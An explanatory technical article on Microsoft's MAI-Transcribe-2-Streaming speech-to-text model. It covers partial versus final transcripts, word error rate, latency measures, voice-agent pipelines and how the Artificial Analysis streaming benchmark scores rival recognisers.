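# Partial transcripts in Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming and their use in voice agents

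## How speech becomes text during a live conversation

MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming, a speech-to-text model that Microsoft released on 1 October 2026, produces text while a person is still talking. The first words appear just over 100 milliseconds after the audio reaches the model, according to Claessens (2026), in *Microsoft lance une IA capable de transcrire la parole en temps réel*. The model corrects its text as more audio arrives, then settles on a final version. Much of the interest in this early text comes from voice agents, which are programs that hold spoken conversations and can use tools, such as a booking system, to carry out requests. An agent that waits for the caller to finish before it starts work leaves the caller listening to silence. 李, in *微软上新三款语音AI模型*, points out that with text available mid-sentence, a customer-service agent can start working out what the caller needs,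 and an assistant can prepare a tool call. The risk is that the words they are working from may still change.

### Batch and streaming transcription

Batch transcription converts speech to text after the recording is complete, while streaming transcription produces text as the audio arrives. Microsoft's *speech to text* documentation for Azure Speech, a cloud service, recommends batch processing for jobs like recorded call-centre conversations and archives of lecture videos, and real-time transcription for live captions, dictation and phone systems that take spoken commands.

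A batch model, however fast, cannot start transcribing a call until the call ends, whereas a streaming model transcribes during the call. Microsoft AI's *MAI Transcribe 2* lists a batch model that processes an hour of audio in ten seconds, but it would still produce no text during an hour-long call. Microsoft's own speech models began with batch transcription. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Transcribe-1.5* described the company's approach at that point as "batch-first" and listed streaming for live applications and voice agents as planned.

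A batch recogniser waits for the end of a sentence and can use it to work out the beginning, but a streaming recogniser has to produce text before the end arrives. In *Introducing Post-Stream Refinement*, SolarRezaei (2026), writing for Microsoft, calls this a fundamental trade-off between speed and accuracy, and says that applications that need instant text have historically had to accept that their fastest results were not always their most accurate.

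### Partial and final transcripts

Suppose a caller rings a restaurant and says "Book a table for fifteen on Friday". Partway through the number, the recogniser has received only "fif" and the start of a t, which could begin either "fifteen" or "fifty", so any text it sends at that point is a guess. If it sends "fifty", it replaces the word a fraction of a second later, when the long vowel and closing n make "fifteen" the better match.

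On a bad phone line, the n that distinguishes "fifteen" from "fifty" may be lost, but the next words can show which number the caller said. If the next word is "two", the number was almost certainly "fifty-two", because "fifteen-two" isn't a number. *Partial transcription in real-time STT pipelines*, published by Gladia, which sells speech recognition, mentions both kinds of evidence. More audio provides more phonetic context (the sounds around an unclear sound), and a language model estimates which word sequences are likely.

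A partial transcript is text that the recogniser may revise as more audio arrives. A final transcript is text that it will not change again. The amount of speech that a final transcript covers depends on the service. According to *Streaming and partial results*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), the AWS recogniser keeps sending partial results until it produces a final one for a "natural speech segment", meaning continuous speech that contains a pause or a change of speaker.

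*Partial vs final results*, from another vendor, Soniox, describes the process in finer detail, treating the transcript as a growing list of tokens, each a small piece of text. Tokens up to a certain point are final, and the rest form a provisional tail. Each message from the server adds tokens to the tail, rewrites it, or makes some of its tokens final. The receiving software therefore has to replace the tail every time. If it only appended new text, the restaurant's screen would show "Book a table for fifty fifteen".

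In this scheme, a token usually becomes final once enough later audio has arrived to remove the doubt about it, which can happen well before the speaker stops. Any remaining provisional tokens become final when the service detects that the speaker's turn has ended. A sentence can therefore be partly final and partly provisional. An agent that waits for final text may wait for a few words or for the whole turn, depending on whose recogniser it uses.

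### Counting the errors

The usual measure of a transcript's accuracy is the word error rate, or WER. Someone first prepares a reference transcript of what the speaker actually said. A program then lines up the recogniser's text with the reference and counts the differences. The speech-recognition vendor smallest.ai sets out the formula in *Pulse ASR ranked #1 on Artificial Analysis*, and in the usual letters it reads:

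WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of substituted words, D the number of deleted words, I the number of inserted words, and N the number of words in the reference. Take the restaurant call again:

- Reference: Book a table for fifteen on Friday
- Transcript: Book table for fifty on a Friday

The transcript omits the first "a" (one deletion), has "fifty" instead of "fifteen" (one substitution) and adds an "a" before "Friday" (one insertion). The reference has seven words, so WER = (1 + 1 + 1) / 7, or about 43%. The number of insertions has no limit, so a bad enough transcript can have a WER above 100%.

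All three errors count equally towards WER, though only the wrong number, "fifty", matters to the restaurant. Correcting just the two small words lowers WER to 14% but leaves the booking wrong, while correcting just the number gives a WER of 29% and a usable request. A low WER makes a wrong booking less likely on average, but it doesn't show which words the recogniser got wrong.

Microsoft AI lists a word error rate of 2.5% for the streaming model, or one error for every forty words spoken. If errors fell at random, about 16% of seven-word requests would contain at least one. The real share is probably lower because errors tend to cluster in difficult audio, but it will be well above 2.5%.

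Testers of a streaming recogniser also need to state which text they scored. If a partial transcript has "fifty" where the final one has "fifteen", the same recogniser gets two different error rates for the same call.

### Three delays

At least three delays matter in a live conversation, and they start and stop at different moments, but product pages often give a single figure for "latency".

Time to first text is the time from when the service receives audio to when it sends its first partial transcript. Final delay is the time from the end of speech to the arrival of the final transcript. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* reports this delay in seconds. The third delay is the wait for end-of-turn detection, which determines whether the speaker has finished and expects an answer or has only paused.

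The timeline below follows the restaurant call. The times are invented, to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Time | Event | Text so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | The caller starts to speak and the service receives the first audio | |
| 300 ms | The first partial transcript arrives | Book |
| 1,500 ms | The recogniser sends a word for the half-spoken number | Book a table for fifty |
| 1,900 ms | The recogniser replaces that word | Book a table for fifteen |
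| 3,000 ms | The caller stops speaking | Book a table for fifteen on |
| 3,150 ms | The final transcript arrives | Book a table for fifteen on Friday |
| 3,700 ms | End-of-turn detection confirms that the caller has finished | Book a table for fifteen on Friday |

Time to first text is 300 ms here, final delay is 150 ms, and the end-of-turn wait is 700 ms. The final delay and the end-of-turn wait overlap because both start when the caller stops speaking. Cutting the final delay from 150 ms to 50 ms would not make the agent answer sooner if it still waits until 3,700 ms to begin.

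The end-of-turn wait is long because a speaker who goes silent may have finished or only paused. The documentation for AssemblyAI's *Universal-3 Pro Streaming*, a commercial recogniser, describes one approach. After 100 ms of silence, the system checks whether the transcript ends in terminal punctuation, such as a full stop or a question mark. If it does, the system ends the turn and sends the text as final. If not, the system keeps listening and ends the turn after 1,000 ms of silence, regardless of punctuation. Both figures are default settings.

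AssemblyAI gives the example of a caller who says "Yeah my credit card number is" and then stops. A system that relied only on a very short silence would end the turn and respond while the caller was still looking for the card. The punctuation check keeps the turn open, but only up to the limit. Under the default setting, the system still ends the turn if the caller needs more than a second to find the card. A longer limit would solve that but delay replies after other sentences that lack clear final punctuation.

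In this kind of design, the system uses the recogniser's text to decide when a turn has ended, so faster and better text can shorten the third delay as well as the second. Improving the text doesn't shorten the third delay if the system simply waits for a fixed period of silence.

### The three-part voice agent

Many voice agents use three models in sequence. A speech recogniser turns the caller's audio into text. A language model reads that text and the conversation so far, then writes a reply. Before replying, it may also query a tool, such as the restaurant's booking system, and read the result. A speech synthesiser then turns the reply into audio. Microsoft AI recommended this arrangement for its older recogniser, MAI-Transcribe-1, combining it with the company's own synthesiser and a language model of the developer's choice.

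The language model receives only the transcribed words. Gladia's *Building AI voice agents* notes that the pipeline loses tone and emotion. The model also can't go back to the recording, so if it receives "fifty", it can't check whether the sound was closer to "fifteen". It may still ask the speaker to confirm the number if a party of fifty seems unlikely.

These agents are also slow. In *LTS-VoiceAgent*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) attribute the delay to running the three steps strictly in sequence, and contrast this with human listeners, who often start thinking before the other person has finished. They still describe the three-part design as the dominant choice for complex tasks, because speech-to-speech models, which take in and produce audio without depending on a separate transcript, often lack deep reasoning.

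Suppose that in the restaurant call the language model needs 500 ms to write the opening of its reply and the synthesiser needs 200 ms to voice it. If the agent starts at 3,700 ms, the caller hears it at 4,400 ms, after 1.4 seconds of silence, half of which was spent confirming the end of the turn. If the agent instead starts when the final transcript arrives at 3,150 ms, and holds the reply until detection confirms that the turn is over, the caller hears it at 3,850 ms. This is an early start, in which the agent begins a reply or tool call before the end of the speaker's turn is confirmed and can still discard it.

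The agent could start some work even earlier, using partial text. At 1,900 ms it has the party size but not the day, so it cannot yet check for a free table, but it could load the restaurant's details or look up which rooms seat fifteen. How useful the early text is therefore depends on where in the sentence the deciding word falls, and here that word is the day, which comes last.

### Revision and self-correction

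An agent that acts early can find that the request has changed under it. This happens for two quite different reasons.

A revision occurs when the recogniser transcribes a word incorrectly and then fixes it. For example, the caller says "fifteen", and the transcript changes from "fifty" to "fifteen". In a self-correction, the recogniser transcribes every word correctly but the speaker changes the request, as in "Book a table for fifteen, no, sixteen on Friday". A perfect transcript of that sentence contains both numbers and has a word error rate (WER) of zero, but an agent that acts on "fifteen" still books a table for the wrong number of people.

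Transcript revisions and speakers' self-corrections call for different safeguards. Software can catch a revision by keeping a copy of the text it acted on and comparing it with each later version. This comparison is not enough to identify a self-correction, because "fifteen" stays in the transcript and new words are only added after it. Identifying the correction requires understanding those words, since "fifteen, no, sixteen" cancels the number but "fifteen, no children" does not.

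Better recognition helps with the recogniser's revisions but not with callers who change their minds. Waiting for final text has the same limit, because the recogniser will not change "fifteen" once it is final, but the caller still can. Waiting for the end of the turn catches corrections made within that turn, but misses the caller who hears the agent start to answer and says "actually, make it sixteen".

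The meaning of a request can also change without any correction. Gladia illustrates partial transcripts with a caller whose transcript reads "My account balance is low" after two seconds and continues "but I topped it up yesterday" after four. The earlier words were correct and did not change, but an agent that had already begun explaining how to add money would be answering a complaint the caller was not making.

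## MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming: how its early text appears and changes

An application that uses MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming keeps a connection to Microsoft's service open during the conversation. It sends the caller's audio in small pieces and receives text in a series of messages. A batch request is simpler. The sample response in Microsoft AI's *MAI Transcribe 1.5 Model Card*, which describes an earlier batch model, contains one combined text for four seconds of audio.

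Developers can connect to the streaming model through a Realtime API or the Azure Speech SDK, according to Le Fil IA's *Microsoft AI lance MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming, modèle de transcription vocale en temps réel* (2026), a machine-written summary of an article from the technology site MarkTechPost. The Realtime API is compatible with OpenAI's WebSocket interface (a WebSocket connection lets either side send a message at any time). The SDK is a Microsoft code library that handles connections, retries and audio flow. The model is also available through Azure Voice Live, Microsoft's interface for live conversations with agents.

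### One sentence through the service

Suppose a traveller phones an airline and says "I need to fly from Austin to Boston on the ninth". The table is an invented example of how the text might develop, not output from the model.

| What the caller has said | Text the application has | Status |
|---|---|---|
| I need | I need | First partial |
| I need to fly from Austin | I need to fly from Boston | Partial, with the wrong city |
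| I need to fly from Austin to Boston | I need to fly from Austin to Boston | Partial, with the city corrected |
| I need to fly from Austin to Boston on the ninth | I need to fly from Austin to Boston on the ninth | Final |

"From Austin" can sound like "from Boston" because the lips close for the m just before the vowel, as they do for a b. Here the recogniser first picks Boston. When the caller then says "to Boston", the recogniser changes the first city to Austin, because a flight from Boston to Boston makes no sense. At 150 words a minute, an ordinary speaking pace, those two words take about 800 ms, long enough for an agent to have started searching for flights from the wrong city.

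The final transcript doesn't show the mistake, so a developer who reads only that text won't see why the agent searched for flights from Boston. The developer also needs a log of every partial transcript with its arrival time. The same log would show how often the model changes its text and how far back a correction can reach. Microsoft AI gives neither figure on its model page.

*Realtime transcription*, OpenAI's guide to its own service, describes a recommended model that returns "transcript deltas" as speech arrives. An application ordinarily adds each delta to the text it already has, but a correction has to replace text. So developers can't tell from compatibility with OpenAI's interface alone how Microsoft's model sends corrections. Anyone who moves an existing program to Microsoft's model should test it with sentences in which an early word is likely to change.

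The language of the call can be uncertain too. 李 reports that the model identifies the language automatically and keeps doing so throughout the conversation. A caller whose first sound is "see" may be starting an English sentence or saying yes in Spanish ("sí"), and the model may have to send its first text before the next word makes the language clear.

### Who decides that the turn is over

In OpenAI's service, the final transcript arrives when the application "commits" the turn, telling the service that this stretch of audio is complete. The application, or other software working with it, therefore has to decide when the caller has finished.

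If an application uses Microsoft's model in the same way, the delays in the earlier restaurant call no longer overlap. The caller stopped speaking at 3,000 ms, and the final transcript took another 150 ms. An application that commits the audio only after end-of-turn detection would do so at 3,700 ms and get the final transcript at 3,850 ms. The caller would wait an extra 150 ms unless the agent worked from the latest partial transcript in the meantime.

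The application could instead commit the audio after a short silence, say 200 ms, and keep waiting in case the caller continues. It would then have final text at 3,350 ms, well before it needed to reply. If the caller resumed, the application would append the new text to the old.

A setting that makes final text arrive sooner can also make it less accurate. Suppose the traveller says "I need to fly from Austin" and pauses to check the destination. If the application commits the audio at that point, the recogniser has to choose a city without the words "to Boston", which had led it to correct "Boston" to "Austin". The wrong city, "Boston", then becomes final. The effect will be worst for callers who pause in the middle of a sentence.

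### What the speed figures measure

Four figures for the model's speed are in circulation. They are close together, but they don't all measure the same delay.

| Figure | Where it comes from | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Just over 100 ms | Microsoft's launch claim | From the service receiving audio to the first text |
| About 128 ms | Microsoft AI's model page | "Model inference", with no start or end point |
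| 0.12 s | Artificial Analysis | Delay for the "first partial transcript" in its test |
| 0.13 s | Artificial Analysis | From the end of speech to the final transcript |

The launch claim, which both Claessens and 李 report, doesn't specify which audio the delay is measured from. At 150 words a minute, a word lasts 400 ms on average. If the delay is measured from the first sound of the sentence, the model has received about a quarter of an average word when it sends its first text. That might be enough for "I", but not for much else. If the delay is measured from when the service receives the end of each word, the text runs about a quarter of a word behind the speaker throughout the sentence. An airline's developer would care more about the delay after each word, because "Austin" is the sixth word of the request and receiving "I" quickly doesn't help find it.

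The 128 ms figure is harder to interpret. "Model inference" usually means the time the model spends computing, excluding network delay. But Microsoft AI uses the same label for the batch model's speed of an hour of audio in ten seconds, which measures processing rate, not delay. The 128 ms may also be Artificial Analysis's final delay of 0.13 s with an extra digit, in which case the label is misleading.

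Whichever delay Microsoft measured, the delay in an application can easily be longer, because collecting audio and sending it over a network add time. Both measurements may be correct. Suppose an application collects 100 ms of audio before sending each piece, messages take 80 ms in total to travel to the service and back, and the model needs 128 ms. Text for the first sound in a piece then reaches the application 308 ms after the caller made that sound.

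Artificial Analysis's figure for the first partial transcript also needs careful interpretation. Artificial Analysis's launch post, which 24/7 Wall St. (2026) reproduces in *Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming claims the top speech-to-text accuracy spot*, ranks the model first for the accuracy of both its final and first partial transcripts. Le Fil IA reports a 2.5% error rate for both and gives this equality as the reason an agent can start reasoning before the caller has finished.

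But the first few words of a sentence could not achieve that score when compared with the whole sentence. The traveller's request has eleven words, so a partial transcript that contains only "I need" lacks nine of them and has a word error rate of 82%. The partial transcripts that Artificial Analysis scored must already have covered nearly all the speech, so their accuracy isn't evidence that text produced partway through a sentence is equally reliable.

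Microsoft also found in internal tests that words appear about twice as fast as with its closest competitor in uses such as live dictation and captions. 李's report of this doesn't name the competitor, give either delay in milliseconds, or describe the languages, recordings and network conditions. Most importantly, it doesn't specify whether a word counted if the model later changed it. If such words counted, a recogniser could do very well by sending its guesses sooner and correcting more of them.

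The comparison probably concerns how soon words first appear, because Microsoft's model is not twice as fast as its competitors at delivering final text. In Artificial Analysis's test, Cartesia's Ink-2 delivered final text faster than Microsoft's model, though with more errors. In a hypothetical case where the closest competitor took 220 ms to show a word and Microsoft's model took 110 ms, a person reading captions might notice the difference, but an agent that waits for the end of the turn would gain little.

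### From batch models to a streaming one

Microsoft released a series of batch models before its streaming model. The first was MAI-Transcribe-1, in April 2026. Microsoft AI's *MAI Transcribe 1 Model Card* lists 25 supported languages, with real-time transcription as a planned feature. Microsoft AI already recommended the model for live captions and dictation because of its low latency. A fast batch model can handle these tasks if the application cuts the speech into short clips and sends each one when it is complete, but no text appears until a clip ends.

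The Letter Two's *Microsoft Debuts MAI-Transcribe-1 Speech-to-Text Model That Tops Whisper, GPT, Gemini Flash* (2026) describes MAI-Transcribe-1 as a bidirectional audio encoder with a transformer-based text decoder. The encoder turns each short slice of sound into a set of numbers, and the decoder, which uses the type of neural network behind most current language models, turns those numbers into text. The encoder is "bidirectional" because it uses the audio both before and after each slice to compute that slice's numbers. Given a recording of the traveller's whole sentence, it would take "to Boston" into account before the decoder wrote the name of the first city. On a live call, when the traveller has just said "Austin", the encoder has no later audio to use.

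To transcribe speech as it arrives, engineers can rerun a bidirectional encoder whenever more audio comes in, so that later sounds can change earlier words, though this means processing the same audio several times. They can also train an encoder that uses only past audio, perhaps with a short look ahead. Microsoft AI's model page doesn't disclose the streaming model's approach, size, training data or rule for when text becomes final. The model's revisions to its text don't reveal the approach either, because a decoder can change its earlier output even when the encoder never looks ahead.

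The next version, MAI-Transcribe-1.5, arrived in June with 43 languages at $0.36 an hour. It lacked streaming and speaker labels, which identify who said what, and Microsoft AI listed both as future work. Speaker labels came with the batch model MAI-Transcribe-2 on 3 September, and streaming followed in a separate model on 1 October, so developers who want live text still have to do without speaker labels.

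Microsoft AI has since said that a newer version, "MAI Transcribe 2.1", has the lowest word error rate among leading models on FLEURS, a benchmark of sentences read aloud in many languages. The model comparison on the same page still includes only MAI Transcribe 2 and MAI Transcribe 2 Streaming. The 2.1 claim most likely refers to the batch model, because the page gives no FLEURS result for streaming.

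### What the streaming model leaves out

| | Batch MAI-Transcribe-2 | MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | 60 | 60 |
| Speaker labels | Yes | No |
| Word-level timestamps | Yes | No |
| Keyword biasing | Yes | No |
| Word error rate on FLEURS, top 25 languages | 3.4% | No figure |
| Promotional price per hour of audio | $0.10 | $0.54 |

The two models cover the same number of languages but may not be equally accurate in all of them. 李 gives the batch model an average error rate of 5.2% on FLEURS. If that average covers all 60 languages equally, the 35 languages outside the top 25 have an average error rate of about 6.5%, nearly twice that of the top group. The streaming model may well show a similar gap, so a developer working in one of those 35 languages would need to test it.

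Many phone agents can manage without speaker labels, because the caller's audio and the agent's voice travel separately. But the labels matter when two people share a phone. If one says "on the ninth" and the other calls out "no, the tenth", the transcript runs their words together. The agent then can't tell from the text whether one person made a correction or a second person disagreed.

Word-level timestamps record when the speaker said each word. Suppose the airline's agent is reading out three flights and the caller interrupts with "that one". A timestamp would help the agent match those words to the flight it was reading out at the time. Without one, the application has only the text's arrival time, which includes recogniser and network delays.

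Keyword biasing lets a developer supply terms that the model should favour, such as product or staff names. Microsoft AI's *MAI Transcribe 2 Model Card* lists it as a feature of the batch model. It would be especially useful for early text, when the recogniser has little context for recognising an unfamiliar name. Some names are hard to spell from their sound, such as Xochitl and Niamh, which appear in a sample transcript for MAI-Transcribe-1.5. A company can give the batch model a list of its employees' names, but with the streaming model it has to correct the names afterwards, perhaps by having the language model compare the transcript with a staff directory.

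The batch model also has a choice of transcription styles. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-2 is the fastest, most accurate and cheapest speech recognition model* describes a "verbatim" setting that keeps filler words and false starts, and a "clean" setting that removes fillers for easier reading. An agent usually needs nearly verbatim text. If a caller says "the ninth, uh, no, the tenth", the agent can do without the "uh", but it needs the "no" to get the date of the flight right.

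The streaming model costs $0.54 per hour of audio, 5.4 times as much as the batch model. A company that transcribes a million minutes of calls a month would pay $9,000 instead of about $1,670. Microsoft has set both prices only until the end of 2026, so the ratio may change. According to Le Fil IA, xAI's competing streaming model costs $0.20 an hour, Meta's costs $0.18, and Google's costs about the same as Microsoft's.

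Microsoft has not published a breakdown of the price difference. Live transcription generally costs more to run than batch transcription, because the provider has to keep computing capacity ready for each open connection, even while the caller is silent. The provider can queue batch jobs and process them together. If the streaming model also processes the same audio several times to revise its text, that would add to the cost.

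Some companies may want both the streaming and batch models. Microsoft AI suggests using the batch model's speaker labels and timestamps to find errors in recorded conversations with voice agents and score whether the agent completed the task. An airline could stream its calls live and transcribe the recordings again overnight, for a total of $0.64 per hour of audio. It could then compare the two transcripts to find calls in which the agent may have acted on the wrong words.

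### When an agent needs text mid-sentence

Microsoft's case for using the streaming model in voice agents depends on the agent starting work while the caller is still mid-sentence, because a fast batch model can also produce text soon after the caller stops. The batch MAI-Transcribe-2 transcribes an hour of audio in ten seconds, which is 360 times faster than speech. At that rate, a four-second request would take about 11 ms. Uploading the clip and starting the job would add to the delay, possibly by much more than that, but computing time need not be the obstacle.

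An agent that does nothing until the turn ends may not need a streaming model. It could send each completed turn to the batch model, which costs less than a fifth as much and supports keyword biasing. But it would have to detect the end of the turn from the sound alone, because it would have no text to check for a finished sentence. It also couldn't show live captions to a caller who expects them.

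Streaming is more useful when the agent can start work before the caller finishes the sentence. Once the airline's agent has "from Austin to Boston", it can fetch the timetable for that route during the 1.2 seconds or so that the caller takes to say "on the ninth". If a city then changes in the transcript, the agent discards the timetable and fetches another, wasting only one query. Buying a ticket at that point would be reckless, because the caller has not yet given a date and the recogniser may still change its text.

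Getting text sooner doesn't remove the other delays in a reply. In its November announcement of a service for building and running voice agents, Microsoft (2026) gives the example of a customer who gets a slow response to a billing question. The developer can inspect a record of the conversation to see whether the delay came from speech recognition, the language model, the billing system or speech synthesis. If the billing system takes two seconds to answer, cutting 100 ms from recognition hardly helps. Sending the query two seconds earlier could hide the whole delay, if the caller has already said which account they're asking about and the recogniser has transcribed it correctly.

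## What the Artificial Analysis test measured

In the launch results that 李 reports, MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming ranked first among 38 models on AA-WER Streaming, a test of live speech recognition from Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models on accuracy, speed and price. Its word error rate was 2.5% for both its final transcripts (0.13 s after speech ended) and its "first partial" transcripts (0.12 s).

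On 3 December 2026 Microsoft AI still listed the model in first place with 2.5%. The previous leader, xAI's Grok Voice Transcribe 2.0, came out on 18 September and so led for less than two weeks. Mistral's *Voxtral Transcribe 3*, dated 1 December, describes another new streaming rival, Voxtral Transcribe Realtime 3.

### Eight hours of English speech

Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology* describes about eight hours of audio from three collections.

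| Collection | What it contains | Recordings | Total length | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-AgentTalk | Speech of the kind people direct at voice agents | 469, of 8 to 109 seconds | 250 minutes | 50% |
| VoxPopuli | English speech from the European Parliament | 628, of 5 to 38 seconds | 119 minutes | 25% |
| Earnings22 | Companies' earnings calls, with technical terms and people talking over each other | 6, of 14 to 22 minutes | 115 minutes | 25% |

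AA-AgentTalk contains recordings of spoken requests, such as publishing a blog post on Tuesday at ten or dimming a chandelier to about 30%. Artificial Analysis keeps this collection private, which makes it hard for developers to train a model on it. The other two collections are public, so some of the models may have been trained on them.

The average AA-AgentTalk recording lasts 32 seconds, or about 80 words at 150 words a minute, which is long for one turn in a phone call. The shortest recording in the whole test lasts five seconds, so the score doesn't cover answers as brief as "yes" or "the ninth". Such answers may well be harder to transcribe, because the recogniser has no surrounding words to use as context.

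Accuracy also varies a lot between the collections. Microsoft's earlier batch model, MAI-Transcribe-1.5, had an error rate of 1.6% on VoxPopuli, 2.0% on AA-AgentTalk and 4.0% on Earnings22, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). The earnings calls have a quarter of the weight but contribute 1.0 percentage point of the 2.4% weighted average. For a company that builds phone agents, the AA-AgentTalk scores, which Artificial Analysis charts separately on its leaderboard, are more useful than the average.

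The weights can also affect which model ranks first. When Artificial Analysis (2026) announced the streaming test on 1 June, a model from ElevenLabs had the most accurate final transcripts on AA-AgentTalk, one from AssemblyAI on VoxPopuli and one from Cartesia on Earnings22. Cartesia's model had the best overall score, by 0.05 percentage points.

### What counts as an error

Before counting errors, the scoring software converts the reference and the recogniser's text to a common form. It ignores capitalisation and fillers such as "uh", expands contractions, and treats "twenty-five" and "25" as the same. It also accepts different ways of grouping the digits in a phone number. Dropping a symbol that carries meaning, such as the dollar sign in "$50", still counts as an error.

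Most of this suits voice agents, since a language model can read "25" as easily as "twenty-five". But the software also ignores most punctuation, which some agents need. The AssemblyAI system described earlier uses a full stop or question mark to decide whether a caller has finished. Misplaced full stops could make such an agent interrupt callers, but a recogniser would lose no points for them in this test.

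The software also accepts more than one spelling of some names, such as "Mateo" and "Matteo". This is reasonable because the two can sound identical, but an agent that searches for a booking under the wrong spelling may fail to find it.

### When the clock starts

Artificial Analysis plays each recording to the recogniser at normal speed, usually in pieces of 20 ms. A separate program, Silero VAD (voice activity detection), detects when speech has ended. At that moment, the test software signals the recogniser to finalise its text and starts timing. Timing stops when the next final transcript arrives, so the result includes network delay.

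Artificial Analysis chose this method because developers of voice agents often use a separate detector in this way. Some recognisers don't accept an instruction to finalise. For those, the test waits up to two seconds for a final transcript, and if none arrives, it scores a partial one.

Microsoft's 0.13 s therefore leaves out the time the detector needs to notice the silence. If the detector took 200 ms, the final transcript would arrive 330 ms after the speaker's last sound. The recogniser can use those 200 ms to catch up on the last few words. This probably helps explain how Deepgram's Flux delivers final text in 0.02 s, network delay included. That leaves almost no time for computing, so Flux must have had its text nearly ready when the instruction came.

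The test also provides little evidence of how well a recogniser can detect the end of a turn by itself. Flux has its own method for handling turns, but the test does not score it separately.

### What "first partial" means

In this test, the "first partial" is the first partial transcript that arrives after the detector decides that speech has ended, not the first text that the recogniser produces for the recording.

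Suppose Artificial Analysis used the restaurant call as a recording. The caller stops speaking at 3,000 ms, and the detector registers this at 3,100 ms. The test compares the first partial transcript to arrive after 3,100 ms with everything the caller said. The recogniser's earlier messages, "Book a table for fifty" at 1,500 ms and the correction to "fifteen" at 1,900 ms, don't affect the score. If the recogniser has already finalised some of the text, the software joins that part to the partial before counting errors.

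The June announcement defined the term slightly differently, as the first transcript, partial or final, after speech ends. The current methodology also starts from the end of speech, but it counts only transcripts that the recogniser marks as partial.

Under this definition, the 2.5% score doesn't measure how accurate Microsoft's text is while someone is still talking, although Le Fil IA inferred that it does. 24/7 Wall St. goes further and describes the two accuracy scores as covering everything a real-time system needs to get right. But a recogniser could get one word in five wrong mid-sentence, correct nearly all of them by the end, and still score 2.5% on both.

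It isn't surprising that the two scores are so close, because by the time speech ends the recogniser has processed the audio that follows all but the last few words and has made most of its corrections. In Artificial Analysis's June results, the error rate of final transcripts was on average only about 0.7 percentage points lower than that of first partials, and for most models there was no real difference.

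Two models improved much more. Mistral's Voxtral Mini Transcribe Realtime went from 9.6% to 5.3%, and OpenAI's GPT Realtime Whisper went from 7.5% to 5.1%. In an 80-word recording, Mistral's improvement of 4.3 points is three or four words. Those may have been the last words of the recording, which the model had not yet transcribed when its first partial arrived.

Artificial Analysis suggests using the first partial when an agent needs text almost instantly and can tolerate more errors, such as when the caller answers a yes-or-no question. There is little reason to do so with Microsoft's model, because the final transcript arrives 10 ms later.

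### Rivals, speed and price

The table compares Microsoft's model with seven rivals. The Flux scores date from June and the Gemini scores from August. The rest come from reports of Microsoft's October launch. Prices are for 1,000 minutes of audio.

| Model | Word error rate, final | Final delay | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming | 2.5% | 0.13 s | $9.00 |
| Grok Voice Transcribe 2.0 (xAI) | 2.7% | 0.49 s | $3.33 |
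| Muse Voice Transcribe (Meta) | 3.1% | 0.16 s | $3.00 |
| Cartesia Ink Preview | 3.1% | 0.11 s | — |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 Realtime | 3.6% | 0.14 s | $6.50 |
| Cartesia Ink-2 | 4.0% | 0.07 s | $4.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe Live (Google) | 4.0% | 0.40 s | $9.00 |
| Deepgram Flux | 7.4% | 0.02 s | $6.50 |

No model is both the fastest and the most accurate. A slower recogniser can use the extra time after the speaker stops to run a larger model, or to go back over the last words with the whole sentence available, though it receives no more speech. Flux takes only 0.02 s, so it has to send more or less what it already has.

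Slower models aren't always more accurate, however. Grok takes almost four times as long as Microsoft's model and makes slightly more errors. Microsoft's model, the two from Cartesia, and Flux are the only ones in the table that no other model beats on both accuracy and delay. Choosing among these four means trading accuracy for speed. Flux is 0.11 s faster than Microsoft's model but makes about three times as many errors. That difference would shorten the caller's 1.4-second wait in the restaurant example by 8%.

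Microsoft's 0.2-percentage-point lead over Grok in accuracy is small for a test of this size. Each of the six earnings calls carries about 4% of the total score, so a model that did five points worse on one call would do 0.2 points worse overall. The methodology describes confidence intervals for a separate ranking of speaker labels but none for word error rate. A product's score can also change while its name stays the same. Ink-2, for example, scored 3.7% in June, with an outside detector deciding when speech had ended, and 4.0% in October. The 0.36 s difference in delay between Microsoft's model and Grok is much harder to attribute to chance.

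Microsoft's model costs three times as much as Muse, a difference of $6 per 1,000 minutes of speech. At 150 words a minute, that is 150,000 words, and an error rate 0.6 percentage points lower means about 900 fewer errors, or two-thirds of a cent per error avoided. That is worth paying to avoid an error that would send a technician to the wrong address, but not to avoid a missing "the". A higher price doesn't reliably mean better accuracy, since Gemini costs the same as Microsoft's model and makes 60% more errors.

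Artificial Analysis tests batch models on the same recordings, which gives an idea of how much accuracy a model loses by working live. Microsoft's batch model, MAI-Transcribe-2, has an error rate of 2.0%, and the streaming model makes about a quarter more errors. The gap is larger for Google's Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, whose error rate is 2.6% in batch and 4.0% in streaming, or about 50% more errors, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Google Gemini 3.5 Transcribe lands #5 on AA-WER with 2.6% error rate* (2026). The lowest batch error rate in September was 1.7%, from StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR takes the top non-streaming speech-to-text spot* (2026).

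Some of these losses may come from the way Artificial Analysis runs the test. Batch models normally receive each earnings call whole, but most streaming models receive it in pieces of about 30 seconds. A streaming model may therefore have to transcribe an executive's name without the introduction, which came in a different piece.

### One request of twelve words

Consider a patient who phones a clinic and says "Move my appointment with Doctor Nguyen to Tuesday the ninth at four". The request has twelve words. If a recogniser had a 2.5% chance of getting each word wrong, independently of the others, the chance of a transcript with no errors would be:

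0.975^12 ≈ 0.74

At Flux's 7.4% error rate, the same calculation gives 0.926^12, or about 0.40. So Microsoft's model would transcribe roughly three in four such requests perfectly, compared with about two in five for Flux.

Real errors tend to occur together. A bad phone line or an unfamiliar accent affects the whole request, and one misheard word can cause errors in the words around it, because the recogniser is more likely to output words that fit together. At a 2.5% word error rate, a hundred requests of twelve words each contain 30 errors. About 26 of those requests have at least one error if the errors fall at random, but only ten do if the errors come in groups of three, with each group in a different request.

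Clustering therefore makes the average request less likely to fail than the calculation suggests, but it concentrates the failures on fewer people. A patient with a poor connection may have trouble with every sentence of the call, including attempts to correct the first mistake.

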